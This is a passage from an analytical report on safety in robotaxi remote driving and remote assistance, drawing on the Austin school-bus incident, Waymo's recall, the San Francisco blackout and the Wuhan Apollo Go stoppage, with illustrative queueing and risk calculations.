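To compensate for the delay, a predictive display uses the commands the driver has already sent to calculate where the car should be now, and draws that position over the older video. At 35 mph with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the drawn car would be nearly 5 metres ahead of the car's position in the video. This should help with steering, because the driver immediately sees the effect of turning the wheel and has less reason to turn it further. The display cannot show a pedestrian who has stepped out since the camera captured the picture.

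Vay's path lines and stopping-distance marker are simpler aids. Some of Vay's drivers find them useful, but Hans and Adamy did not compare drivers with and without them, so it isn't clear how many mistakes these aids prevent.

There is more evidence about training. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) followed 14 of Vay's drivers over 24,222 km. Abrupt steering, braking and acceleration became less common over roughly the first 600 km. They became slightly more common between 800 and 1,000 km, which could reflect routine, overconfidence or chance in such a small group.

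Hans and colleagues also tested whether remote drivers need training for the particular streets they will drive on. Drivers with this training made a harsh left-hand steering movement once every 110 km, compared with once every 19 km for drivers with only general training. The two groups had similar amounts of remote-driving experience, but the locally trained drivers covered 1,833 km on 9 km of streets, driving each stretch about 200 times on average. The others drove 1,670 km across a 1,767 km network, so they were often on streets they hardly knew. The different roads and the repetition, rather than the training, could account for much of the gap.

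A comparison of two kinds of local training has a similar problem, because the groups differed in experience. Drivers who studied each section of road in detail braked more gently than those who practised typical scenarios, but drivers with more than 500 km of experience drove 77% of the distance in the first group and only 9% in the second. Hans and colleagues (two of the three authors work for Vay) recommend scenario training in general, with detailed preparation for difficult places such as the Las Vegas Strip. This is sensible and affordable, but their data do not show that it works better than the alternatives.

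Remote drivers need training. Interventions fall sharply during training, and putting a beginner in charge of an empty car on a public road would be reckless. Vay starts its trainees on private ground and keeps a safety driver in the car for the whole programme. But trainees with 200 to 800 km of experience still had at least one intervention every 290 km, so a remotely driven car needs some protection against its driver's mistakes.

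### Letting the car overrule the driver

Shared control protects against a remote driver's errors by having the car override commands that would lead to a collision. The car can do this without waiting for the network. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) reviews two earlier studies that found fewer collisions with shared control than with direct control.

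In Vay's results, only the 69 interventions involving other road users or obstacles, 38% of the total, were clearly for mistakes that collision avoidance addresses. Collision avoidance would not make a driver stop for a sign at an empty junction, and it would correct a lane departure only if there was something to hit. To prevent the other mistakes, the car would also have to recognise signs, lights and lane markings, which would bring it closer to having an ADS.

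Brecht and colleagues asked eight specialists from research and industry to compare the six concepts for dividing the work between vehicle and person. The specialists watched simulations of five situations in which an ADS had got stuck, and rated each concept on several measures. The table shows three of the rankings, with 1 as the best.

| Concept | Low risk from human error | Low mental demand | Controllability |
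|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Shared control | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Trajectory guidance | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Waypoint guidance | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Interactive path planning | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Correction of perception | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The specialists ranked direct control last for both human error and mental demand, but first for controllability, meaning how well the person can assess a situation and respond to it. A person in direct control can change their mind at any moment, whereas a remote assistant usually can't alter a decision after sending it, which matters when the scene keeps changing. For a left turn through a gap in busy traffic, the specialists ranked shared control first and direct control second.

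Shared control also ranked first overall, because it suited the widest range of situations. But it ranked last when the ADS had stopped for an object that did not exist, because the car blocks the remote driver's attempts to drive through anything it detects as an obstacle. Brecht and colleagues therefore want the driver to be able to correct or overrule the car's perception. This would also allow the driver to dismiss a real obstacle by mistake, perhaps because it is outside the camera's view.

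This conflict is especially awkward for a company that uses remote driving as a last resort, because its staff take over when the ADS may already have misunderstood the scene. Automatic braking might have prevented the collisions with the fence and the barricade, if the cars detected those obstacles. It is less likely to have helped with a stump hidden in grass. Tesla does not state in its published narratives whether any automatic braking was active.

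The rankings are the opinions of specialists who saw only diagrams of how each concept works and never operated one. They also assumed that the rest of the ADS was working and that direct control had no collision avoidance, which gave shared control an advantage by definition. Brecht and colleagues recommend that a service combine shared control with interactive path planning and correction of perception, using remote driving mainly where traffic is moving or the view is poor. They prefer remote assistance where the problem is static and easy to see. In remote assistance, the person's mistakes affect the vehicle only if the ADS accepts them.

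## Errors of people who advise the vehicle

Remote assistants make mistakes by giving a car wrong answers, such as telling it that a closed lane is open. They do not drive the car, so they cannot brake too late or drift out of a lane as Vay's trainees did. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes an error from January 2024, when a Waymo drove through a red light because a remote worker gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car. No injuries were reported.

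### From request to answer

The ADS usually sends a request when it detects a situation that it cannot interpret with confidence. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and the ADS requests help identifying which lane they close. Waymo's cars also send requests when they could continue without help. For instance, they can treat dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, but during a blackout in San Francisco they sent staff a spike of requests to confirm what they had detected, according to The Spokesman-Review.

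Waymo's software passes each request to an available assistant who is certified for that type of question. Assistants do not follow particular cars, so the person who answers is usually seeing the scene for the first time. Assistants have live video from the outside cameras, which they can rewind, and a 3D picture of what the ADS has detected. If the ADS has misread the scene, the 3D picture contains the same mistake, so only the video can reveal it.

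The answer can take several forms. The last column of this table is an inference from the companies' descriptions.

| What the assistant provides | Example | What the ADS can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the cabin | The car is empty | No check needed before steering |
| A fact about the scene | The cones close the left lane | Its own uncertain reading of the same scene |
| A lane to use | Move to the outer lane | Objects and traffic it detects in that lane |
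| A path | Pull into a private driveway so that a truck can pass | Objects it detects along the path |

When Motional's cars request help, they stop and send a proposed plan. The assistant approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. Motional also told Senator Markey in a letter that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, but only about 6% by March 2026. These shares do not show how much rarer requests have become. But if cars now get around most obstacles by themselves, the remaining questions probably need more judgement.

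Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and its ADS has usually resolved the question by then. When an answer arrives, the ADS can follow it, delay or decline. It may also stop and need someone to collect the car.

The companies have planned for cases where nobody replies. Interiano wrote that a missing answer should not affect the safety of an Aurora truck, which would pull off the freeway by itself. Software can easily detect a missing answer, but a wrong one is harder to detect because it arrives in the same form as a right one.

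### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes clear weather and an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane and a 35 mph limit. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both its stop arms, the stop signs that swing out from its side. Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and remain stopped.

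An empty Waymo I-PACE driving itself east was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

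The ADS had correctly stopped the car before it asked for help, but the car then acted on the assistant's wrong answer. If nobody had answered, the car might well have stayed where it was until the bus moved off. Waymo told the senator that asking for more context is "a helpful safety redundancy", but a second check adds safety only if either check alone is enough to keep the car still.

NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No", so the explanations here are guesses. The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and the assistant could have been answering no to either. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, which may have made the signals look inactive. Choppy video could also miss the flashes of a strobing light, which is dark part of the time, though it should still show the stop arms.

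The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated information. The published facts give little support to either explanation. Waymo requires all its assistants to hold a driving licence, and this one worked in Michigan. An ordinary delay of a fraction of a second would not hide signals that were active while the Waymo stopped and four cars passed, but a frozen picture could.

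International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) connects the incident to NHTSA's inquiry into whether Waymo's school-bus software update worked. The software had detected enough to stop the vehicle. A better update could have prevented this violation either by raising the ADS's confidence enough that it did not request advice or by preventing it from following the advice.

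NTSB is also investigating similar incidents in Austin, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the agency had added another case, from 25 March. By early December 2026, NTSB had not determined a probable cause or published a final report. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

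*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no ticket over a school bus since March. That is encouraging, but a ticket requires a recorded violation. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

### Whether the car can reject a wrong answer

The companies' main defence is that the ADS does not have to do what an assistant suggests. Waymo wrote that its ADS is designed to refuse unsafe paths and that it tests this with every software release. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro describe similar checks. The senator's office attributes this assurance to all seven companies, but Tesla's published letter instead describes limits on remote commands, including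 checks on the connection and the state of the car.

The examples in the letters are mostly physical, such as an object in the planned path or the cyclist who made a Waymo wait. Lidar can detect a cyclist regardless of what the remote assistant says, so this kind of check is largely independent of the advice. In Austin, a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong, because the lane past the bus was apparently clear and the danger was that a child might step into it.

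The risk from bad advice is the product of three factors:

chance of a request × chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the ADS accepts the wrong answer.

Only requests that are still open when the answer arrives count. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, and every other figure in this example is invented. Suppose an assistant answers one open request per 1,000 miles, or 4,000 a week. If one answer in 200 is wrong and the ADS accepts one wrong answer in ten, the fleet follows bad advice twice a week:

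4,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 2.

Most of these mistakes, such as choosing the slower of two lanes, would do no harm. If the ADS accepts nine out of ten wrong answers, the figure rises to 18 a week.

The ADS is likely to accept most answers because it asks mainly when its own evidence is weak, and so has little with which to contradict them. Suppose it meets 1,000 buses whose signals it cannot read clearly, and the signals are active on 600 of them. If assistants are right 99% of the time, they wrongly answer "No" for 6 of those 600 and correctly answer "No" for 396 of the other 400. Only 1.5% of the 402 "No" answers are wrong, so an ADS that goes by the more likely explanation will accept all of them, including the six mistakes.

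Now suppose the ADS calculates a 99.9% probability that the signals are active. Among 100,000 such buses, assistants would wrongly answer "No" 999 times and correctly answer "No" 99 times. About 91% of the "No" answers would be wrong, so the ADS should reject them, although with such strong evidence it would have little need to request help.

This argument is weaker because Waymo's vehicles send requests even when the ADS could confidently proceed. In those cases the ADS has its own grounds for rejecting a bad answer, so it might accept few of them. Waymo has not published how many of its requests are of this kind.

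The same problem makes rejection hard to test. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 weekly requests are hard, and assistants give 16 of their 20 wrong answers on these. The ADS accepts 90% of wrong answers to hard requests and 1% of wrong answers to easy ones. A tester who gives wrong answers to a random sample of requests will find that the ADS accepts about 10% of them, which suggests two incidents a week. The real number is about 14, because the software and the assistants tend to make mistakes on the same scenes, as could happen when a camera lens is dirty. A useful test would therefore concentrate on the kinds of requests that assistants get wrong.

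However, the ADS does not have to act on the more likely explanation. A 1.5% chance of driving past active signals is high when children are boarding, and waiting for the bus takes perhaps a minute. A company could require two assistants to answer "No" before the car moves. Only about one pair of "No" answers in 6,500 would be wrong if their mistakes were independent, but they would not be fully independent because both people would be watching the same video.

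Under a stricter rule, a car that has stopped for a school bus would stay stopped even if an adviser answered "No". Advice could then make the car more cautious but not less. However, the car might wait behind an empty, parked bus and block the street, so even this rule would need some way to end the wait.

### Who answers the requests

The companies' letters and their further replies to the senator's office show large differences in staffing.

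| Company | Where assistants work | Driving licence | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Motional | Las Vegas | US, with a few exceptions for disability | – |
| Nuro | United States | US | – |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | US, held for at least three years | 7.5 hours of active work, plus breaks |
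| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Philippine licence for overseas staff | Typically 9 hours |
| Zoox | United States | US | – |

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, and about half of its assistants work in the Philippines. Those in the Philippines need a Philippine licence, a clean driving record and good English, and Waymo trains them in local American road rules. A specialist team in the United States handles the more complex tasks, such as responding to a collision or talking to the police. All assistants must pass a test for each type of request before they handle live ones, and recertify every six months.

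The senator's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one, because road rules differ. The concern is reasonable for questions like the one in Austin, since many countries do not require oncoming traffic to stop for a school bus. But a licence from one American state is only indirect evidence that someone knows another state's rules or can apply them to what a video shows. Waymo's tests for particular requests would be more relevant evidence if it published the results. Someone in Michigan gave the wrong answer in Austin, so the error does not show that the Philippine staff are less reliable.

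Working conditions may matter as much as location. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and speed, which could discourage them from rewinding the video to check a doubtful detail. It also suspends an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake until they have had more training, which should encourage care. Koopman imagines a sleepy, unlicensed teenager pressing "proceed" as a call-centre timer runs down. Waymo's rules on licences, training and drug tests rule out much of that scenario, but the time pressure is plausible. Koopman worries more that competition will push companies with bigger fleets towards the cheapest staff the law allows.

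Policies on tiredness vary too. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's 12-hour shifts include night work. Aurora has a fatigue programme and lets staff report tiredness without penalty. None of the letters gives an error rate, so the results cannot be compared. Motional wrote that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss on its service, but a count of crashes would not have included the Austin incident.

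Outside evidence about Waymo's programme comes mainly from an audit. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had reviewed its remote assistance over several months. The auditors examined training and working practices and spent several days at a site. They also checked whether the staff's work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. They concluded that Waymo followed the best practice published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group.

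The audit is useful evidence that the training exists and that staff follow the procedures, but it does not show how often they are wrong. Waymo's announcement gives no error rate and does not mention a test of whether the ADS rejects bad answers. Koopman argues in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* that the standard, an AVSC document, needs much more work on practical safety problems. He also rejects the idea, apparently based on it, that assistants have no role in safety. The Austin incident came about two months after the announcement. One wrong answer does not contradict the audit, which assessed the programme's procedures, but it shows that people can make serious mistakes within an approved process.

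### Whether assistants are drivers

The companies say their assistants do not drive. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that assistants provide guidance and that their information is "just one additional input". Shi and colleagues' test supports this position, because an assistant's answer about a bus's lights enters at the sense stage, and the ADS still plans the movement and steers.

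In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a computer, yet the person pressing it is driving. Peña said that the vehicle is always "in charge" of the driving task, but Koopman argues that a person may still be performing part of it. The standard definition of the task supports Koopman because it includes watching the road, which a person does when deciding whether a traffic light is red.

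The pedal comparison is limited because a driver can lift their foot at any moment, while an assistant who has answered "No" may be unable to retract it before the car moves. Koopman also suggests classifying a Waymo as Level 2 while it waits for help. At Level 2, a person supervises continuously and can take over at once. Waymo's assistants join for a few seconds and have no brake, so the label would give them a duty they cannot carry out.

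Koopman's later work with the journalist Junko Yoshida is more moderate. He accepts that nobody overseas is steering robotaxis through American cities, but adds that calling the assistants non-drivers is "not quite true either". He proposes replacing the two categories with six roles: operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. The assistant in Austin would presumably be a decider. These roles describe the work better than either side's slogan because they include people who determine what a car does without controlling how it moves.

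Senator Markey's office argues that assistants have significant power over the cars and that the companies have concealed how much the cars depend on them, though it does not claim that most assistants are remote drivers. The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* criticises alarmism about both the assistants' role and their location. Changing Lanes, a newsletter, argues that using remote assistance is no scandal, but that staff in another country are harder to oversee and hold accountable.

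Whether a remote worker is labeled an assistant or a driver matters most after a crash. Yoshida notes in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* that the law is unclear about who is responsible if an assistant's bad advice causes one. Koopman describes an assistant in Central America advising a car in Oklahoma, where state law treats the automated driving system as responsible for traffic violations. If the advice led to a pedestrian's death, he argues, nobody would be responsible, because a computer cannot be held accountable for a death and the assistant would be abroad.

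Koopman advises against solving this by blaming assistants, because they could be held responsible for a computer's failure. He would hold the manufacturer responsible whenever its automated driving system accepts bad advice. He also wants states to require assistants to hold a licence for the type of vehicle and to work in a specified jurisdiction, such as the state where the cars operate. States would also require training records and logs of who answered each request.

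Politicians have focused on the staff who advise the vehicles. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Republican Representative Buddy Carter had asked the Transportation Department to investigate Waymo's workers in the Philippines. In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's practices and was preparing a bill covering where assistants are located, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting.

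Rules about advisers' qualifications could make wrong answers less common, but they would not affect how often the ADS requests advice or whether it accepts wrong advice. Making the manufacturer liable would give it a reason to improve all three. The companies say the ADS always makes the final decision. If so, the company that built it should be responsible for the advice it accepts.

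## Failures that stop many vehicles at once

The assistant in Novi who answered "No" to a question about a school bus sent only one car past it. Other failures affect hundreds of cars within an hour, because the cars in a fleet share driving software, a control centre, and the public mobile networks and electricity supply. Common-cause failures can disable a whole fleet, as well as both computers in one car.

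A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 affected 829 Waymo robotaxis, and at least 63 of them had to be collected in one day. If the same 829 vehicles each broke down once a year at random, Waymo would have two or three to collect on a typical day, which a city can cope with.

### One software release in 3,067 cars

In mid-September 2025 Waymo put a new release of its driving software into wide use. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new release changed how the automated driving system predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on past the flashing red lights to make way for it.

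The fault came from a combination of old and new code. The feature for making way had not caused this behaviour before, and a test of the new prediction method alone might have found nothing wrong. Every car ran the same combination, so Waymo listed all 3,067 as defective.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed an urgent update on every car between 5 and 17 November, so the recall in December was a legal formality. Waymo knew of no collisions, but it had received 12 citations for violations between 25 September and 14 November.

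That is about one citation every four days across the fleet. A single car with the same defect would have received one every

3,067 × 50 days ÷ 12 ≈ 12,800 days,

or 35 years. A large fleet therefore reveals rare faults quickly, and its owner can correct every car within days. But until then, every car has the fault.

Companies can limit the damage by trying a new release on a few cars first, but this would probably not have exposed the school-bus defect. If 5% of the fleet had run the release for two weeks, the expected number of citations would have been about 0.17, which gives roughly a five in six chance of seeing none. Reviewing every encounter with a school bus would work better than waiting for citations. Waymo's own monitoring found the case on 22 September, which did not lead to a citation.

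Violations continued after the update. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin school officials had identified at least three after 17 November. NTSB is investigating others from January 2026, including the one that followed the assistant's wrong answer. The inquiry that NHTSA opened in November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal, schools have documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

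The update may have worked even though NHTSA found that most incidents came after it. The defective release was in wide use for about two months, and nearly a year has passed since then, so incidents could have become less frequent. The same violation can also have different causes. The update addressed the cars' attempts to make way for the bus but could not prevent a remote assistant from misreading the bus's lights. NHTSA is examining the causes of the later incidents.

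When every car has the same defect, a company cannot replace the faulty cars with sound ones. It can go back to the previous software release, but this brings back any problems the new one had fixed. Otherwise it has to restrict the whole fleet or accept the risk until a repair is ready. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported a demand that Waymo stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the procedures that can lead to "fleet grounding", which means taking every car off the road.

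Waymo later used partial restrictions after the recall over flooded roads, tightening its weather limits and changing its maps while engineers worked on a permanent repair. NHTSA (2026) recorded that every affected vehicle had these changes by 20 April. A restriction can therefore reach a fleet as fast as a defect can, and usually before a repair does.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. When a Waymo requested confirmation at a dark signal instead of immediately treating it as a four-way stop, it waited at the junction until a remote assistant answered.

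Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its taxi service, this account of the day:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark, and for several hours the cars have no notable trouble |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, answers slow down, and some cars are left standing at dark junctions |
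| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up the work of parking cars or returning them to the depot |
| Next day | Service resumes, except in areas still without power |

The sun set shortly before 5 p.m., and the darkness might have made unlit signals harder to recognise, though Waymo does not mention it as a cause.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stop that a car cannot end without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to collect the remaining cars, some of which were parked out of the way of traffic.

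The number of long stops overstates how often the cars had trouble at dark signals, because it includes cars held up by congestion or by other drivers. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* quotes a company statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop.

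According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), which summarised a public hearing on the blackout in March 2026, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency crews. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The summary also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 of the cars were in the area.

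Waymo told the regulator it knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand. That figure leaves out cars that got in the way but that crews did not move. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services, so crews had trouble getting help from the control centre when they most needed it. In one case, the company took almost an hour to respond. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, told the hearing that police and firefighters were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

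Smith, a legal scholar, argues that the jams also raise a question about the cars' level of automation. Smith thinks a car should arguably count as Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits for advice, in a way that a human driver would not.

### Why the backlog appeared so suddenly

A simple model shows how a control centre can cope for hours and then fall behind within minutes. It is illustrative and does not reconstruct the evening. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide. Suppose all 70 were helping the 829 cars in San Francisco, and each request took 30 seconds. Together they could answer

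70 × 2 = 140 requests a minute.

The table shows what happens as the cars send requests more often, assuming that the requests arrive at random.

| Each car sends a request every | Requests per minute | Average wait for a free assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 41 | Practically none |
| 6.4 minutes | 130 | About 3 seconds |
| 4 minutes | 207 | Keeps growing |

Tripling the number of requests from 41 to 130 a minute makes almost no difference to the wait, so a company that monitored only waiting times would get little warning of an overload. At 207 a minute, requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them, and the queue grows by 67 a minute. After ten minutes, about 670 requests are waiting, and a new one waits nearly five minutes.

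In reality the queue would stop growing, because a waiting car doesn't send more requests. Suppose each car drives for four minutes after an answer before it needs another. The assistants release 140 cars a minute, so 560 cars are moving at any time. The other 269, about a third of the fleet, are stopped, and each waits about two minutes.

If traffic jams made the scenes harder to interpret and each answer took a minute instead of 30 seconds, the assistants would release only 70 cars a minute. Then 280 cars would be moving and 549 would be stopped, each for nearly eight minutes, which is four times as long as with 30-second answers.

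The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam may require releasing particular cars first. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may tell a car to go while the one in front is still waiting for an answer, and that instruction may be out of date by the time the road is clear.

The model has limits. The 829 cars were not all in the area at the same time. The number of assistants dates from two months later, and the assistants also serve other cities. If all 3,000 cars in the fleet asked for help every 20 minutes, that would make 150 requests a minute, too many for 70 people to answer at this speed. Waymo's cars must therefore need help less often or get it faster.

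Sharing assistants between cities usually helps, because one city may be quiet while another is busy. But it also means that a blackout in San Francisco could delay answers to cars in Phoenix. Waymo's filing does not mention whether this happened. Some tasks also depend on a smaller group. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only Waymo's Event Response Team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, so cars could wait longer for that team than for advice.

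### Fewer requests or more staff

In the model, a company would need 104 assistants to keep up with 207 requests a minute. That is about 50% more than Waymo had, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary evening. Reducing the requests would be cheaper, because 70 assistants could keep up if each car sent one every eight minutes instead of every four.

Waymo's main changes follow this approach. Staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests about dark signals. An automatic alert warns the company when these requests rise suddenly. At the hearing, Waymo also mentioned more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most important problems first.

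Fewer requests also mean fewer checks by a person. If a car mistakes a working red light for a dark one, perhaps because a truck hides part of it, an assistant might notice the error. Software that takes account of a blackout in the area may be more likely to accept the mistaken reading. The risk is probably highest while power is returning, when some signals work and others don't.

Waymo has not published a test of these changes in another large blackout. At the hearing, it declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster. It told the state regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules. Smith instead wants companies, regulators and local officials to plan together for overloaded assistants, lost communications and blocked roads. Local officials seem essential to this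 planning because a company that can measure its own queue may still not know that one of its cars is in front of a fire engine.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, many robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that calls to the police began at 8:57 p.m. The police blamed a suspected system failure and said that nobody was injured. A traffic police officer said that 100 or more cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

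Some cars stopped on elevated roads, where passengers could not safely get out. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a man whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. His car stopped on an elevated ring road, and although its doors would open, he stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. These stops were more dangerous than waiting at a dark junction, where drivers are already slowing down.

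The cause remains unknown. In July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) noted that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details. After about half an hour, an automated message in the passenger's car mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems was more likely than a failure of the driving software. The message fits this explanation, but a faulty command or software update could also have stopped so many cars at once. An attacker who gained control of the central systems might be able to do the same deliberately.

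If Zhu is right, the cars' response to the lost connection was a bigger problem than the loss. Zhu also said the cars should ideally have pulled over. An ADS that can perceive the road and steer doesn't need a network to reach the next exit or a free stretch of shoulder. A self-driving car that stops in its lane whenever it loses contact with the control centre gives up one of the main safety advantages of onboard driving.

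China's government seems to have reached a similar view. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary by 数智研究社, describes a draft national standard from June that requires an ADS to manage by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The commentary also attributes the Wuhan stoppage to lost communication, but it gives no evidence for this.

The stoppage also affected other companies. According to The Star, the authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April, reviewed the whole industry, and gradually resumed issuing permits in some cities after the review ended in late June. Baidu's service in Wuhan was closed for about four months. On 3 August, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) that people could book Baidu's cars again in three districts.

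### The same events with remote drivers

Now suppose that remote drivers were driving all of these cars, one driver per car, with no ADS on board.

The school-bus defect could not have occurred in that form in remotely driven cars, because no software decides when they pass a bus. Their drivers would have made their own mistakes, though. Five vehicles with people at the wheel passed the stopped bus in Austin on 12 January, so human judgement is not much of a safeguard here. A company also can't correct the habits of hundreds of drivers with one update. But remotely driven cars share the software that carries steering and braking commands, and a defective release could take the brakes away from every driver at once, which would be far more dangerous than misjudging a bus.

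In the San Francisco blackout, a remotely driven fleet might have done better as long as the mobile network kept working. A remote driver can see that a signal is dark and take turns with the other traffic, without sending a request to anyone. The blackout would have made each driver's work harder but would not have created a queue of requests, because every car would already have had its own driver. The company would have needed 829 drivers if all the cars were moving at once.

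However, the fleet would have depended much more on the network. The 5G Automotive Association assumes that four cameras need 32 megabits a second, so ten cars queuing at one dark junction would need to upload 320 megabits a second, possibly through a single mast. Many residents would be using the same network because their home internet had stopped working. Waymo blamed its delays on the number of requests, which suggests that its cars could still communicate with staff. It did not report whether the connection was good enough for remote driving.

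A power failure at a control centre would also affect the two kinds of vehicle differently. Waymo has four centres, so if one closed, the other three could still answer requests, though more slowly, and most cars could keep driving in the meantime. If 829 remote drivers were split equally between two centres and one lost power, about 415 cars would lose their drivers at once. The drivers at the other centre would all be busy and would have to park their own cars before taking over any others. Backup power would reduce this risk, but a fire alarm could still empty the building.

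A sudden loss of communication, as Zhu suspects in Wuhan, would be the worst case for remote driving. Suppose 100 moving cars lost their drivers and braked firmly, and one in ten had another vehicle behind it. With the 27% collision rate from Brettin and colleagues' simulation, the expected number of rear-end collisions would be

100 × 0.1 × 0.27 ≈ 3.

If half the cars had another vehicle behind them, as they might on a busy evening, there would be 13 or 14 collisions. The simulation used traffic on a road with a 50 km/h limit, so its results may not apply to a ring road. The collisions would happen within seconds of each other in different parts of the city, and emergency crews would have to reach all of them.

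A remotely driven fleet could recover from a lost connection faster than a self-driving fleet, because every undamaged car would have a driver ready when the connection returned. A company that keeps only a few remote drivers for emergencies would not have this advantage. If ten drivers had to move 100 stranded cars and each car took three minutes, clearing them all would take half an hour.

An onboard stopping system like the one Brettin and colleagues propose would prevent many of the collisions by letting the cars pull over without a connection. One car can usually find a gap at the kerb, but dozens of cars on the same road might not all find somewhere to stop, because they would need the same few gaps.

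## Attacks on the vehicle, the link and the control centre

Nobody has shown that an attacker caused the stoppage in Wuhan, but an attacker could try to cause a similar one. Calculations for accidental failures would not apply to such an attack, because its time and place would not be random. Two mobile carriers rarely fail together by accident, but an attacker can jam both to disconnect a car, and can wait to do so until a truck is close behind it.

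### What an attacker could reach

The table compares a self-driving car that accepts advice with a remotely driven car that has no automated driving system (ADS).

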